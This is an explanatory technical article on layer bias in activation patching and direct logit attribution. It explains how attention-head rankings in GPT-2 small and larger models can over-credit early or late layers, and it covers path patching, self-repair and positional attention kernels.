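# Layer bias in activation patching: when and why early-layer attention heads dominate rankings by direct effect

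## How attention heads are ranked by their effect on an answer

Activation patching is a technique for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular answer. A researcher runs the network on two similar inputs, copies one internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the answer changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained model does by working out the computation inside it. Researchers often apply patching to a language model's attention heads, which carry information from one place in a text to another. They measure each head in turn, rank the heads by their effect on the answer, and often begin explaining the model's behaviour with the heads at the top.

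Such a ranking compares heads from different layers of the model, and a scoring method can favour some layers regardless of the behaviour being studied. Heads in early layers sometimes rank highest. Whether their high rank is justified depends on what the score measures, which in turn depends on how a head works.

### Heads and the residual stream

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and a higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. Each position in the text has a vector of numbers, which starts as an embedding that encodes the token and its place in the sequence. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position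 separately.

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) turns the total at the final position into logits. Because the total is a sum, a researcher can separate it into the contributions of each component. This is slightly complicated by the fact that the model rescales the vector before each layer uses it, by an amount that depends on the whole vector. Researchers commonly treat that scale as fixed when they calculate each component's contribution.

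Each head adds its own vector to the stream. At position *i* that vector is

$$h(x)_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position *j*, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of the head's attention that goes to position *j*. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from $x_j$, and the output matrix $W_O$ converts the result into a vector the size of the residual stream. The query and key matrices set the attention weights by comparing positions. Researchers can therefore separately study where a head reads, which the attention weights determine, and what it writes, which depends on the value and output matrices.

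GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a common test case in this research. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, 144 heads in all. Researchers number layers and heads from zero and write head 6 of layer 9 as 9.6.

Software usually stacks the results of a layer's twelve heads and multiplies them by one large output matrix. This gives the same result as adding twelve separate vectors, but the sum no longer shows each head's contribution, so any change to a single head has to come before the multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that intervened after it. On a word-copying task in GPT-2 small, the top five heads by the faulty method did not overlap with the top five by the corrected one.

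### A pair of prompts and a measure

The running example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. They measured success by the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, they found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the model gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

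Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference because it suits a model that adds its components' outputs together. A head that writes the same vector each time shifts the logit difference by roughly the same amount each time. Its effect on the answer's probability is less consistent, since adding 2 to the answer's logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Taking the difference also cancels any effect common to both names, so a head that makes a name more likely in general raises both logits equally and scores zero.

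The example needs a second prompt with a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", whose answer is "John". The clean run is the model's pass over the first prompt, and the corrupted run is its pass over the second. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that this pairing leaves out a lot by design. Everything before the changed name is identical in the two prompts, and GPT-2 can use only the text up to each position, so patching those earlier positions changes nothing. Patching also misses the parts of the model that recognise the kind of sentence or predict a name at the end, because they work alike in both runs, even though the model could hardly do the task without them.

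Another way to corrupt a prompt is to add random noise to the embedding of the key word. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compare the two methods and recommend swapping words, because noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training. With noise, first-layer head 0.10 appeared to harm performance on the running example, although Wang and colleagues had evidence that it helps. Swapping names did not produce this result. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise affects early layers most because their heads take in the noised embeddings directly. The way a prompt is corrupted can therefore be enough to give an early head a misleading score.

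### Patching one head

For a single head, say 8.6, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, store the output of every head, and record the logit difference.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, and when the computation reaches head 8.6, replace that head's output with the stored one from the clean run.
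4. Let the model continue from there, so that everything after the patch recomputes.
5. Record the new logit difference and work out how much of the gap between the first two runs it has closed.

Practice in 2026 is much the same. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), for instance, replaces one head's output just before the output matrix and lets every other component run unmodified. The last step gives the normalised score:

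$$\text{score} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where *LD* stands for the logit difference. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), a study of transformers trained on a problem in number theory, uses the same fraction for patches to the residual stream. A score of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and a score of 1 that one head brought back the whole of the clean preference. The score can fall below 0, when the patch pushes the model further towards the wrong name, and it can exceed 1.

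The *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, a notebook for TransformerLens, a software library for this kind of work, applies the procedure to eight prompts like the example. The mean logit difference is 3.55 in the clean runs and −3.55 in the corrupted ones. These values are symmetric because the prompts come in pairs, and each prompt is the corrupted version of the other. The pairing also cancels GPT-2 small's bias of about one logit toward "John" over "Mary". The gap between the two means is 7.10, so a patch that moved the logit difference from −3.55 to −2.13 would score 1.42 / 7.10 = 0.2.

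Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch can raise the logit difference merely by damaging the model, because the corrupted run starts with a much higher logit for the wrong name. With the figures above, a patch that made the two names equally likely would bring the logit difference to 0 and get a middling score of 0.5 without restoring the right answer. Looking at the two logits separately helps to catch this.

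The patch can also go from the corrupted run into the clean one. Patching clean into corrupted tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted into clean tests whether the behaviour needs it. Heimersheim and Nanda use an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to show how far the results can diverge. A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, patching clean values into it finds the neuron but misses the head, because the head's output is useless without "Peace". Patching corrupted values into the clean run finds both. A late component's stored output already reflects what earlier components computed, so it can restore the answer by itself, while an early component can restore it only if later components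 also receive the rest of the input they need.

### From 144 scores to a ranked list

Scoring every head takes one more run of the model per head. The scores fill a grid, with a row for each layer and a column for each head, which researchers usually colour as a heat map. Sorting the scores gives the ranked list. Some researchers sort by absolute value so that heads that work strongly against the right answer also rank high. Zhang and Nanda count a head as detected if its score is at least two standard deviations from the mean.

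In the running example, heads in the first layers do not rank highest. Averaging over 500 prompts, Zhang and Nanda detected five heads that help (5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9) and two that hurt (10.7 and 11.10). The same heads stand out in the TransformerLens run, along with 3.0 and 6.9. In the notebook's interpretation, the heads in layers 3 to 6 detect the repeated name, those in layers 7 and 8 move that information to the end of the sentence, and later heads copy the remaining name into the answer.

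The list changes with the prompts, even when the model, task and score stay the same. Zhang and Nanda also tried leaving the second "John" alone and replacing the first two names with unrelated ones. The helpful heads were then 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, the harmful ones were still 10.7 and 11.10, and no head below layer 9 remained on the list. Changing different words moved the top of the list several layers deeper.

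Researchers also rank different quantities:

- The total effect of a head is the change in the answer when a researcher alters that head and recomputes everything after it. The procedure above measures this.
- The direct effect is the part of that change which does not pass through later components. It has a definite meaning only once the researcher says which components stay fixed; Wang and colleagues hold the other attention heads fixed and let the MLPs respond.
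- Direct logit attribution involves no intervention. It projects the vector that a head wrote in an ordinary run onto the direction in the residual stream that separates "Mary" from "John".

Terms for these measurements are used loosely, especially "direct effect". Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, uses it for the head's vector multiplied by the unembedding, which is direct logit attribution. *HydraHead* (2026) uses it for activation patching itself, but describes all other components as keeping their clean values, which later components do not do in an ordinary patch. The choice of meaning matters even in the running example, where direct logit attribution ranks heads 9.6 and 9.9 highest.

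### What would count as bias

A ranked list scores heads in layer 0 and layer 11 on one scale, even though patches in these layers pass through different amounts of later computation. After a patch in layer 0, eleven more layers of heads recompute, and any of them can amplify the change, pass it on or cancel it. A patch in layer 11 passes through only the last MLP and the unembedding. Scores can also overlap. If head 3.0 affects the answer through head 8.6, patching either one may restore some of the same signal, so the scores need not add up to 1.

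Dividing by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs does not correct this, because the gap is the same for all 144 heads and cannot change their order. *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination* (2025) gives two other ways to normalise head scores, dividing each by the total for its layer or for the whole model. Only dividing by the layer total can change the order, and the paper describes this method as "robust to layer-scale differences".

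Layer bias is a score's tendency to rank heads in certain layers higher than their part in the behaviour warrants. It can favour late layers as well as early ones. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) scores components by what they write directly onto the output, and lists over-crediting late layers as a limitation of this approach. The location of the leading heads also varies. *Beyond Head Importance* (2026) examined four transformers that process video and found important heads mostly in the middle or middle-to-late layers, though the peak in one model moved to shallower layers when the task changed. In Huang's copying task, by contrast, four of the five leading heads were in layers 0 and 1.

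Early heads may rank first because the behaviour really depends on them, so a ranking dominated by early heads does not prove bias. The score accurately measures the patch's effect. Bias arises when someone treats it as a measure of the head's importance to the behaviour, and detecting that bias requires evidence of the head's role that does not come from the score.

The clearest case in GPT-2 is the MLP of layer 0. Patching it has a large effect on the running example, which the TransformerLens notebook calls misleading. Removing this MLP ruins the performance of GPT-2 small in general, and the notebook's best guess is that later layers use its output as a kind of extended embedding of the tokens. The prompts differ only in the second name, so a component that passes tokens on is bound to score well. Zhang and Nanda found a similar effect on factual questions in the larger GPT-2 XL, when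 they patched the MLPs of five neighbouring layers at a time. Scores were high for the first three layers, whose windows all include layer 0, and they attributed this to the influence of the first MLP "regardless of the task". The top of such a list is therefore not the mechanism of the task, even though the scores are correct.

Head 3.0 is also fairly early and scores well on the running example, but it attends from the second occurrence of a name to the first, which is the comparison the task requires.

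One sign of bias is that heads with no part in the behaviour score about as high as the top-ranked heads from the same layers. A weaker sign is that the same heads rank highest for unrelated behaviours, since a head could contribute to all of them. Heads 5.5 and 6.9, for example, are induction heads, which find an earlier copy of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. This helps the model continue any repeated text, and GPT-2 small seems to reuse these heads here to notice a repeated name.

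Head 0.10 is harder to judge. It is one of Huang's five highest-ranked heads, and Zhang and Nanda, following Wang and colleagues, describe it as a head that signals a repeated name in the running example. Huang's prompts list four words and then repeat the first three. The ranking can't show whether the head helps perform both tasks or ranks high on Huang's because a disturbance in layer 0 reaches every later layer.

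## Choosing which effect to measure, and which layers each choice favours

The effect of patching a head like 0.10 can spread through every later layer. A researcher can limit this by freezing some of the later components, which means holding them at the outputs they had before the patch. The change can then reach the answer only by the routes left open. The choice of what to freeze therefore affects which layers the leading heads come from.

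### Three measures from one sum

Call the last position in the prompt, where the model predicts the next token, *T*. In symbols, the final residual stream at *T* is the embedding $e_T$, plus the vector $a^k_T$ from each head *k* and the vector $m^l_T$ from the MLP of each layer *l*. Normalising it and multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the logits:

$$r_T = e_T + \sum_k a^k_T + \sum_l m^l_T, \qquad \text{logits} = W_U\, N(r_T)$$

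Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) derive the same equation in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. The equation is exact, but the normalisation *N* prevents it from splitting into one contribution per component.

The logit difference needs only one direction. Let *u* be the row of $W_U$ for "Mary" minus the row for "John", adjusted for the fixed weights inside *N*, and let *s* be the scale. Apart from a constant,

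$$LD = \frac{u \cdot r_T}{s}$$

With *s* held at its value from the run under study, direct logit attribution gives head *k* the share

$$\text{DLA}(k) = \frac{u \cdot a^k_T}{s}$$

The shares of all the heads, the MLPs and the embedding add up to the logit difference. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) divide a head's share further, by the position the head read from, to find heads that draw more on a user's instruction than on a conflicting system instruction. Their derivation ignores the normalisation. According to Gema and colleagues, ignoring the scale changes the size of the scores at a given output step but not their order.

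The other two measures require an intervention. Replace the output of head *k* with its output from the corrupted run, written $\tilde a^k$, at every position in the clean run. The total effect is the resulting fall in the logit difference when everything later recomputes:

$$\text{total}(k) = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD(a^k \to \tilde a^k)$$

A path-patched direct effect is the same fall when a chosen set *F* of later components keeps its clean outputs:

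$$\text{direct}_F(k) = LD_{\text{clean}} - LD(a^k \to \tilde a^k,\ F \text{ frozen})$$

In both cases, a positive number means that the head supports the right answer. If *s* also stays at its clean value, the sum for $r_T$ turns this into

$$\text{direct}_F(k) = \frac{1}{s}\, u \cdot \Big[ (a^k_T - \tilde a^k_T) + \sum_{c \notin F} (c_T - \tilde c_T) \Big]$$

where the sum covers the later components that are still live, and $\tilde c_T$ is what component *c* writes at *T* after recomputing. If *F* is empty, the result is the total effect. If *F* contains every later head and MLP, the sum disappears, leaving the head's share with its clean output minus its share with its corrupted one.

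This fully frozen effect differs from direct logit attribution, which *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) also calls the direct effect. A head that writes the same vector on both prompts has a path-patched direct effect of zero, even if its attribution is large. The two measures agree when the replacement output adds nothing in the direction *u*, for example when a researcher sets the head's output to zero.

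### Freezing attention leaves out work at earlier tokens

Many path-patching experiments freeze all later attention heads, which restricts the score to what the patched head writes at the final position. Only attention moves information between positions, so if every later head keeps its clean output, a change at an earlier token stays at that token. It has no effect on the answer, whether the MLPs are frozen or recomputed.

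Head 3.0, which scores well under an ordinary patch, writes its useful output at the second "John", four tokens before the end of the prompt. Freezing later attention stops that output from reaching the final "to", so the head can score only through whatever it also writes at "to" itself. The heads in layers 7 and 8 do write at "to", but they act through the later name-copying heads, so freezing those heads blocks their effect as well.

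Whether a head's effect is zero depends on the position it writes to, so an early-layer head that writes at the final position can still have a nonzero effect. In practice, though, freezing attention seems to remove more of the influence of the model's first half than of its second. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) describes an experiment that skips a layer for earlier tokens and measures the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half had hardly any effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top, while skipping layers in the first half mattered much more. The experiment skipped whole layers, so it does not show which heads were responsible.

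### Freezing the MLPs or leaving them live

*HydraHead* ranks a model's heads because it keeps full attention for only a minority of them and gives the rest a more efficient substitute. When it patches a head, it freezes the later attention outputs at their clean values so that later heads can't compensate and hide the patched head's importance. The description of this step doesn't mention freezing the MLPs, but according to the explanation of the formula, all other components stay in their clean state, which would freeze the MLPs too. The paper also calls ordinary patching a "direct effect", so a reader could reproduce three different measures from the same text.

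Whether the MLPs are frozen matters most for early heads. In GPT-2 small, a head in layer 0 has twelve MLPs after it, including the one in its own layer. A change at the final position can pass through or bypass each of them, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 routes to the output. A head in layer 11 has one MLP after it and so two routes. With the MLPs frozen, every head has only one route. The extra routes may raise or lower a head's score, because an MLP can amplify a change or cancel it, but they allow an early head's score to differ much more from its value with the MLPs frozen than a late head's can.

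These routes can carry a lot of the effect. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. They traced the models' bias toward answers in a certain position or of a certain length, and found that 82% of the effect was indirect, passing through later components. Separate analyses attributed 0.63 of this indirect effect to MLPs and 0.39 to attention, so the two figures need not add up to 1. For such a behaviour, two researchers who both report a "direct effect" could get quite different rankings if only one of them froze the MLPs.

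*HydraHead* adds a second score to compensate for freezing later attention in the first. Heads that affect the answer with later attention frozen are "receivers", and the procedure then looks for "senders", earlier heads that feed the receivers. In a clean run, it replaces a candidate's contribution to the receivers' inputs with its contribution from the corrupted run, and measures the fall in the answer. Senders found in one round become receivers in the next, and on long-context retrieval the search found no new contributions after about two rounds. Each head keeps the larger of its two scores, so an early head can rank well even if it writes nothing toward the answer itself.

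The results suggest that adding senders widened the range of layers containing important heads but did not produce a ranking led by early heads. *HydraHead* plots each head's contribution to the logits, and in that plot the heads critical to retrieval are mainly in deeper layers. The causal scores identified 29 of the 448 heads in Qwen3-1.7B as critical, and these were scattered across layers. Ten layers contained both a critical head and several that the paper considered replaceable. The final selection, which also considered general ability, still included few heads from the first 18 of the model's 28 layers.

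### A worked example with three heads

Suppose that three heads all write at the final position, and that the replacement for each head's output is zero.

- Head A is early and writes 1.0 logits toward the right answer. A later layer reads this and writes 0.9 in the opposite direction.
- Head B is early and writes 0.1 in a direction that has no effect on the answer by itself. A later head reads that direction with a gain of 8, and so writes 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 toward the answer.
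- Head C is late and writes 0.6 toward the answer, with nothing after it that responds.

| Head | Everything later frozen | Attention frozen, MLPs live | Nothing frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (early) | 1.0 | 0.1 if an MLP does the erasing, 1.0 if a head does | 0.1 |
| B (early) | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| C (late) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The heads rank A, C, B by direct effect and B, C, A by total effect. The late head, C, is second in both rankings, while the early heads, A and B, swap places. So direct effects do not always favour late layers, nor total effects early ones. Direct effect overstates an early head's importance when later layers remove its output, and understates it when the head works through other heads.

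The middle column is harder to predict because it depends on which component erases A's output. If an MLP erases it, leaving the MLPs live reduces A to 0.1 and gives the order C, A, B. If an attention head erases it, A still ranks first. Freezing attention to prevent compensation also prevents any erasure by attention heads.

Direct logit attribution assigns the 0.8 that began with head B to the later head that wrote it. That is correct if the question is which head put the answer into the residual stream, but it would be a mistake to conclude that head B could be removed without loss.

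### Evidence that direct measures over-credit late layers

*Through the Looking Glass* compares the direct credit that components receive with the effect of removing them, in a model with GPT-2 small's architecture. The components are single MLP neurons and single attention-head channels rather than whole heads. The later half of the model received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing its 16 highest-scoring components changed only slightly more predictions (32%, against 29% for the top 16 in the earlier half). According to the paper, models trained by other people do not always show this pattern.

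Part of the explanation is how much of a vector's direction is preserved by the time it reaches the output. In the same model, a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third keeps up to eight tenths. Middle layers also pass information to later layers in directions that the unembedding does not read. When the paper scored the link between an earlier component and a later one by projecting the earlier component's output through the unembedding, the scores had a correlation of −0.02, which suggests no link. Using the later component's own input directions for both raised the correlation to 0.28. Direct logit attribution uses the unembedding for every layer, so it misses most of what these middle-layer components contribute.

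Mukherjee and Sitaram found a similar gap in 41 judge models. They ranked components by direct logit attribution and by the effect of knocking them out, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.31. The correlation was below 0.5 for 95% of the judges. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while causal effect peaked at layer 18. Most of the effect was indirect, so direct logit attribution missed much of it, because it measures only what each component writes directly to the output.

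High direct scores in late layers are not always a mistake. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports that layers in the second half have little influence on the computations of later layers but are equally important for the output. Most of the effect of such layers is therefore direct. A heat map with bright late layers would not have been enough to show bias, and the evidence in the other two papers comes from comparing direct credit with causal effect.

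Different scores can also select heads from different stages of one process. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, gave four models a series of worked examples, one of which followed the wrong rule. One of their scores combined a head's attention to particular examples with how much its output changed when those examples were wrong, and it selected heads in early to middle layers. The other measured how much the bad example reduced a head's contribution to the correct answer relative to the wrong one, and it selected late heads. Masking a few of the selected heads improved performance by more than 10%. Masking the earlier heads also reduced what the late heads contributed to the wrong rule. A ranking by logit contribution alone would have listed the late heads and missed the earlier ones that influenced them.

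### Evidence that direct measures over-credit early layers

The opposite error has a well-documented case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers of eight heads. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, followed the output of head 0.2 through the model. They measured how much of it was still present in the residual stream $r$ at each stage with the ratio

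$$\text{PR} = \frac{r \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}$$

where *a* is the head's output. The ratio was about 1 after the head wrote and stayed there until the end of layer 1. After the attention heads of layer 2, it fell to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction to head 0.2, and together they removed about 91% of its output.

To check that these heads were responding to head 0.2, the researchers subtracted its output from the six heads' value inputs. The ratio after layer 2's attention heads was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so the erasure had depended on head 0.2's output. They interpret the erasure as memory management, in which later components free up limited room in the residual stream by clearing information the model no longer needs.

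Direct logit attribution counts what head 0.2 wrote in full, and counts the erasure as a separate, negative contribution by other heads. Across 30 samples of training text, the two contributions had a correlation of −0.70, and the erasing heads cancelled 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution on average. A ranked list would show the early head with a large score and the heads that cancel it near the bottom.

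Janiak and colleagues then wrote four prompts designed to exploit this. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". Head 0.2's direct logit attribution favours "bottom" over "top". It hardly changed when they replaced the head's input with unrelated text 300 times. The head writes toward "bottom" whatever the text is about, so it cannot be computing the answer. The scores of four other high-scoring heads changed a great deal under the same test.

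Path patching would avoid the error for this head even with everything later frozen, because the head's output is nearly the same on any prompt, so its clean and corrupted outputs barely differ. The error would be harder to avoid for a head whose output changes with the prompt but is then erased by later heads. With everything later frozen, that head's direct effect would be large, and leaving only the MLPs live would not help, because attention heads do the erasing. Janiak and colleagues recommend using prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching to measure indirect effects. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and they do not claim to know how common such heads are.

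### Retrieval heads and the limits of a corrected score

Larger models show both tendencies. Gema and colleagues looked for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the model must use a sentence's meaning rather than copy its words. Their method, Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), is a form of direct logit attribution. It projects each head's output onto the answer token's direction, then takes the part that comes from the relevant sentence and subtracts the part that comes from irrelevant text, adjusted for length.

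They used the same score to find the top ten groups of heads in each of six models, where the heads in a group share keys and values. In the three Qwen3 models, all ten were in the last quarter of the layers, for instance layers 29 to 34 of 36 in Qwen3-8B. The top groups in Gemma-3-27B were also concentrated in late layers. Those in OLMo-3.1-32B covered layers 27 to 57 of 64, and those in Gemma-3-12B covered the full depth, from layer 0 to layer 47 of 48.

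Gema and colleagues recognise that the band of high-scoring late heads could result from how the score is calculated. Late heads have fewer components after them to redirect their output, so their projections onto the answer can be larger for that reason alone. They note that the projection leaves out the scale of the final normalisation, later attention heads that amplify or cancel a head's output, and MLPs that turn that output into something useful for the answer.

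Gema and colleagues' first check used a tuned lens, which has a learned map for each layer that converts the residual stream there into a prediction of the model's final output. Replacing the plain projection with the map for each head's layer accounts for what later layers typically do to the signal. On Gemma-3-27B, the high scores remained between layers 35 and 60, except for two additional heads in layer 11. They take this as evidence that the concentration in late layers is real.

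The check is limited because the learned map is linear, so it cannot represent an MLP that responds non-linearly to a head's output, as the researchers acknowledge. It also works on one position at a time, so it does not help with heads that act at earlier tokens. The corrected score was not clearly better at finding important heads. When the researchers removed the top heads of Gemma-3-27B, removing those selected with the tuned lens did more damage than removing those selected by the original score for large sets, but less for small sets.

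A second check used activation patching on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, recomputing everything after the patched head. The top ten heads were again mostly in upper layers (22 to 35 in Qwen3-8B and 35 to 45 in Gemma-3-12B), but only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. The agreement about layers is also weaker than it looks, because the test copied clean outputs into a run without a usable version of the relevant sentence. As the "Nobel Peace" example showed, patching in this direction can miss an early head whose output is useless without the rest of the input.

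In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS selected several heads in layer 0 that patching did not. Gema and colleagues offer two explanations and say they can't decide between them. The scores may be an artefact of the projection, because a layer-0 head writes before any MLP has acted and later layers may cancel the part of its output that points toward the answer. Alternatively, the heads may really contribute, but other heads compensate when a researcher changes one head at a time. In that case, LOCOS correctly selects them and patching underestimates their contribution.

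In five of the six models, including Gemma-3-12B, ablating the top 50 LOCOS heads together reduced performance on the retrieval task almost to nothing. This shows that the set matters as a whole, but it could still contain a few layer-0 heads that have no effect, since the other heads might account for all of the drop.

### Self-repair and breakage by layer

A total effect can mislead as well, because later components may behave differently once a researcher has altered a head. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda measured how often this happens on ordinary text, rather than on a single task. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, and compared the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct logit attribution:

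$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. This is the amount that other parts of the model have compensated for.

They did this for seven models, from Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B, and averaged each head's result over the 2% of tokens where its direct contribution was highest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair. In early layers, the values often fell below zero, a region of the plot that Rushing and Nanda label "Early-Layer Breakage". Removing one of these heads lowered the logit by more than the head's direct contribution, because later components performed worse without it. Ranking heads by direct effect therefore understates how much removing these early heads lowers the logit, and overstates it for many late heads.

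In the three-head example, head B is a case of breakage. Its direct contribution is 0, but removing it causes a drop of 0.8. Breakage does not show that a head is specific to the behaviour, because removing a head that supplies general information about the tokens would also cause it, much as removing the layer-0 MLP of GPT-2 small does. Rushing and Nanda did not investigate breakage further.

The amount of repair varied so much that no simple correction would work. For some heads, it differed widely from one token to the next, and on some tokens it exceeded the original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Other heads had substantial direct contributions that were not clearly related to the effect of ablating them. In *Through the Looking Glass*, removing the 4, 16 or 64 components with the highest contributions lowered the answer's logit by 42% to 50% of the sum of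 their direct contributions.

Some of the repair needs no response from later heads or MLPs. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. If *S* is the scale before ablation and *S′* the scale after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

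If a token has a logit of 10, ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5, and *S/S′* is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this mechanism may account for 30% of self-repair. It also explains how the last heads in Pythia-1B can show repair even though no attention or MLP comes after them.

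Measuring the logit difference reduces the problem because the difference is smaller than the logits themselves, so rescaling restores less of it. In the running example, where the difference averages 3.56, a 2% change would add back only about 0.07. The choice of ablation can also reduce the problem. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale fell on 91% of the selected tokens when the replacement came from other text, on 99% when it was the head's average output, and on all of them when it was zero.

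The rest of the repair can have two causes, erasure and backup. Head A in the example has a self-repair of 0.9 because removing it also removes the reason for the erasure. Rushing and Nanda found small sets of MLP neurons that work this way. A backup head that becomes active only after the ablation could produce the same 0.9. The ablated head never had much net influence on the answer if its output was being erased, but it had its full influence if a backup replaced it. These are also the two explanations for the layer-0 heads in Gemma-3-12B.

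The ordinary run can help distinguish erasing components from backup components. In that run, an erasing component already writes against the answer in proportion to what the early head wrote, as Janiak and colleagues found in GELU-4L, whereas a backup component writes little until the head is ablated. This can be checked by comparing each later component's direct logit attribution before and after the ablation.

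### Using the measures together

Each measure misses something different, so comparing two of them is often more informative than ranking heads by either one. If a head has a high attribution but a low total effect, the next step is to look for erasure or backup. A head with a low direct effect but a high total effect probably works through later components, which path patching from that head to possible receivers can identify. For either comparison, the researcher needs to state which heads and MLPs were frozen, whether the final scale was frozen, and at which positions the patch was applied.

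| Measure | What is frozen | Layers it tends to favour | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct logit attribution | No rerun; the final scale is treated as fixed | Often late; early where later layers erase what a head wrote | Late: *Through the Looking Glass*, Mukherjee and Sitaram. Early: Janiak and colleagues. Late in most models, with unexplained layer-0 heads in one: Gema and colleagues |
| Attribution with a tuned lens | No rerun; a learned map stands in for later layers | Late in the one model tested, plus two heads in layer 11 | Gema and colleagues |
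| Path-patched direct effect, later heads and MLPs frozen | All later heads and MLPs, and sometimes the final scale | Heads that write at the final position, often late ones | Follows from the formula; no direct comparison by layer |
| Path-patched direct effect, MLPs live | All later heads | Heads that write at the final position; early ones among them have more routes through MLPs | Follows from the formula; *HydraHead* adds sender scores for the heads this leaves out |
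| Total effect | Nothing | No fixed direction; breakage raises early heads and self-repair lowers late ones | Rushing and Nanda; mostly upper layers in the two models that Gema and colleagues patched |

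## Checking whether the leading early heads attend by position

Early heads may lead a ranking because they attend by position, giving the same weights to the same positions whatever tokens are there. An attention map can suggest this, for example if a head attends to the previous token on every prompt. The map alone doesn't show whether the attention really depends on position or whether this could have raised the head's score, so both need checking. With matched prompts like those in the running example, positional attention alone can't raise a score, but it can in other experimental setups.

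### Token and position in a first-layer score

In GPT-2, the input to layer 0 at position *j* is a token embedding plus a position embedding. A head decides how much to read from *j* by comparing the query at its own position *i* with the key at *j*. The key is a linear function of the input, so it is also a sum of a token part and a position part, and the attention score divides in the same way:

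$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k^{\text{tok}}_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{q_i \cdot k^{\text{pos}}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total. The sum therefore becomes a product:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\text{pos}_{ij}\, c_{ij}}{\sum_m \text{pos}_{im}\, c_{im}}$$

The content factor $c_{ij}$ is the exponential of the token term, and $\text{pos}_{ij}$ is the softmax of the position terms alone. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, calls $\text{pos}_{ij}$ the head's positional kernel. It is the attention pattern the head would have if all the tokens were identical. If the kernel gives 0.5 to the previous token and 0.05 to a token ten places back, the two draw equal attention only when the distant token's content factor is ten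 times as large as the previous token's. A head is more positional the less its content factors differ between tokens.

The division is approximate because the model normalises each input by an amount that depends on the token and the position together. In the six heads it was meant for, Gibson's approximation of the keys typically moved about 5% of the attention to the wrong positions.

The kernels in layer 0 of GPT-2 small have three shapes. Local kernels concentrate on nearby tokens, and in the extreme case the head attends only to the previous token. Others decay slowly over a longer stretch of text, and some are close to uniform. A kernel's shape depends little on what the current token is, and the kernel shifts with that token's position. Every head has a kernel, so finding one is not evidence that the head attends by position. A head with a uniform kernel may select tokens entirely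 by content.

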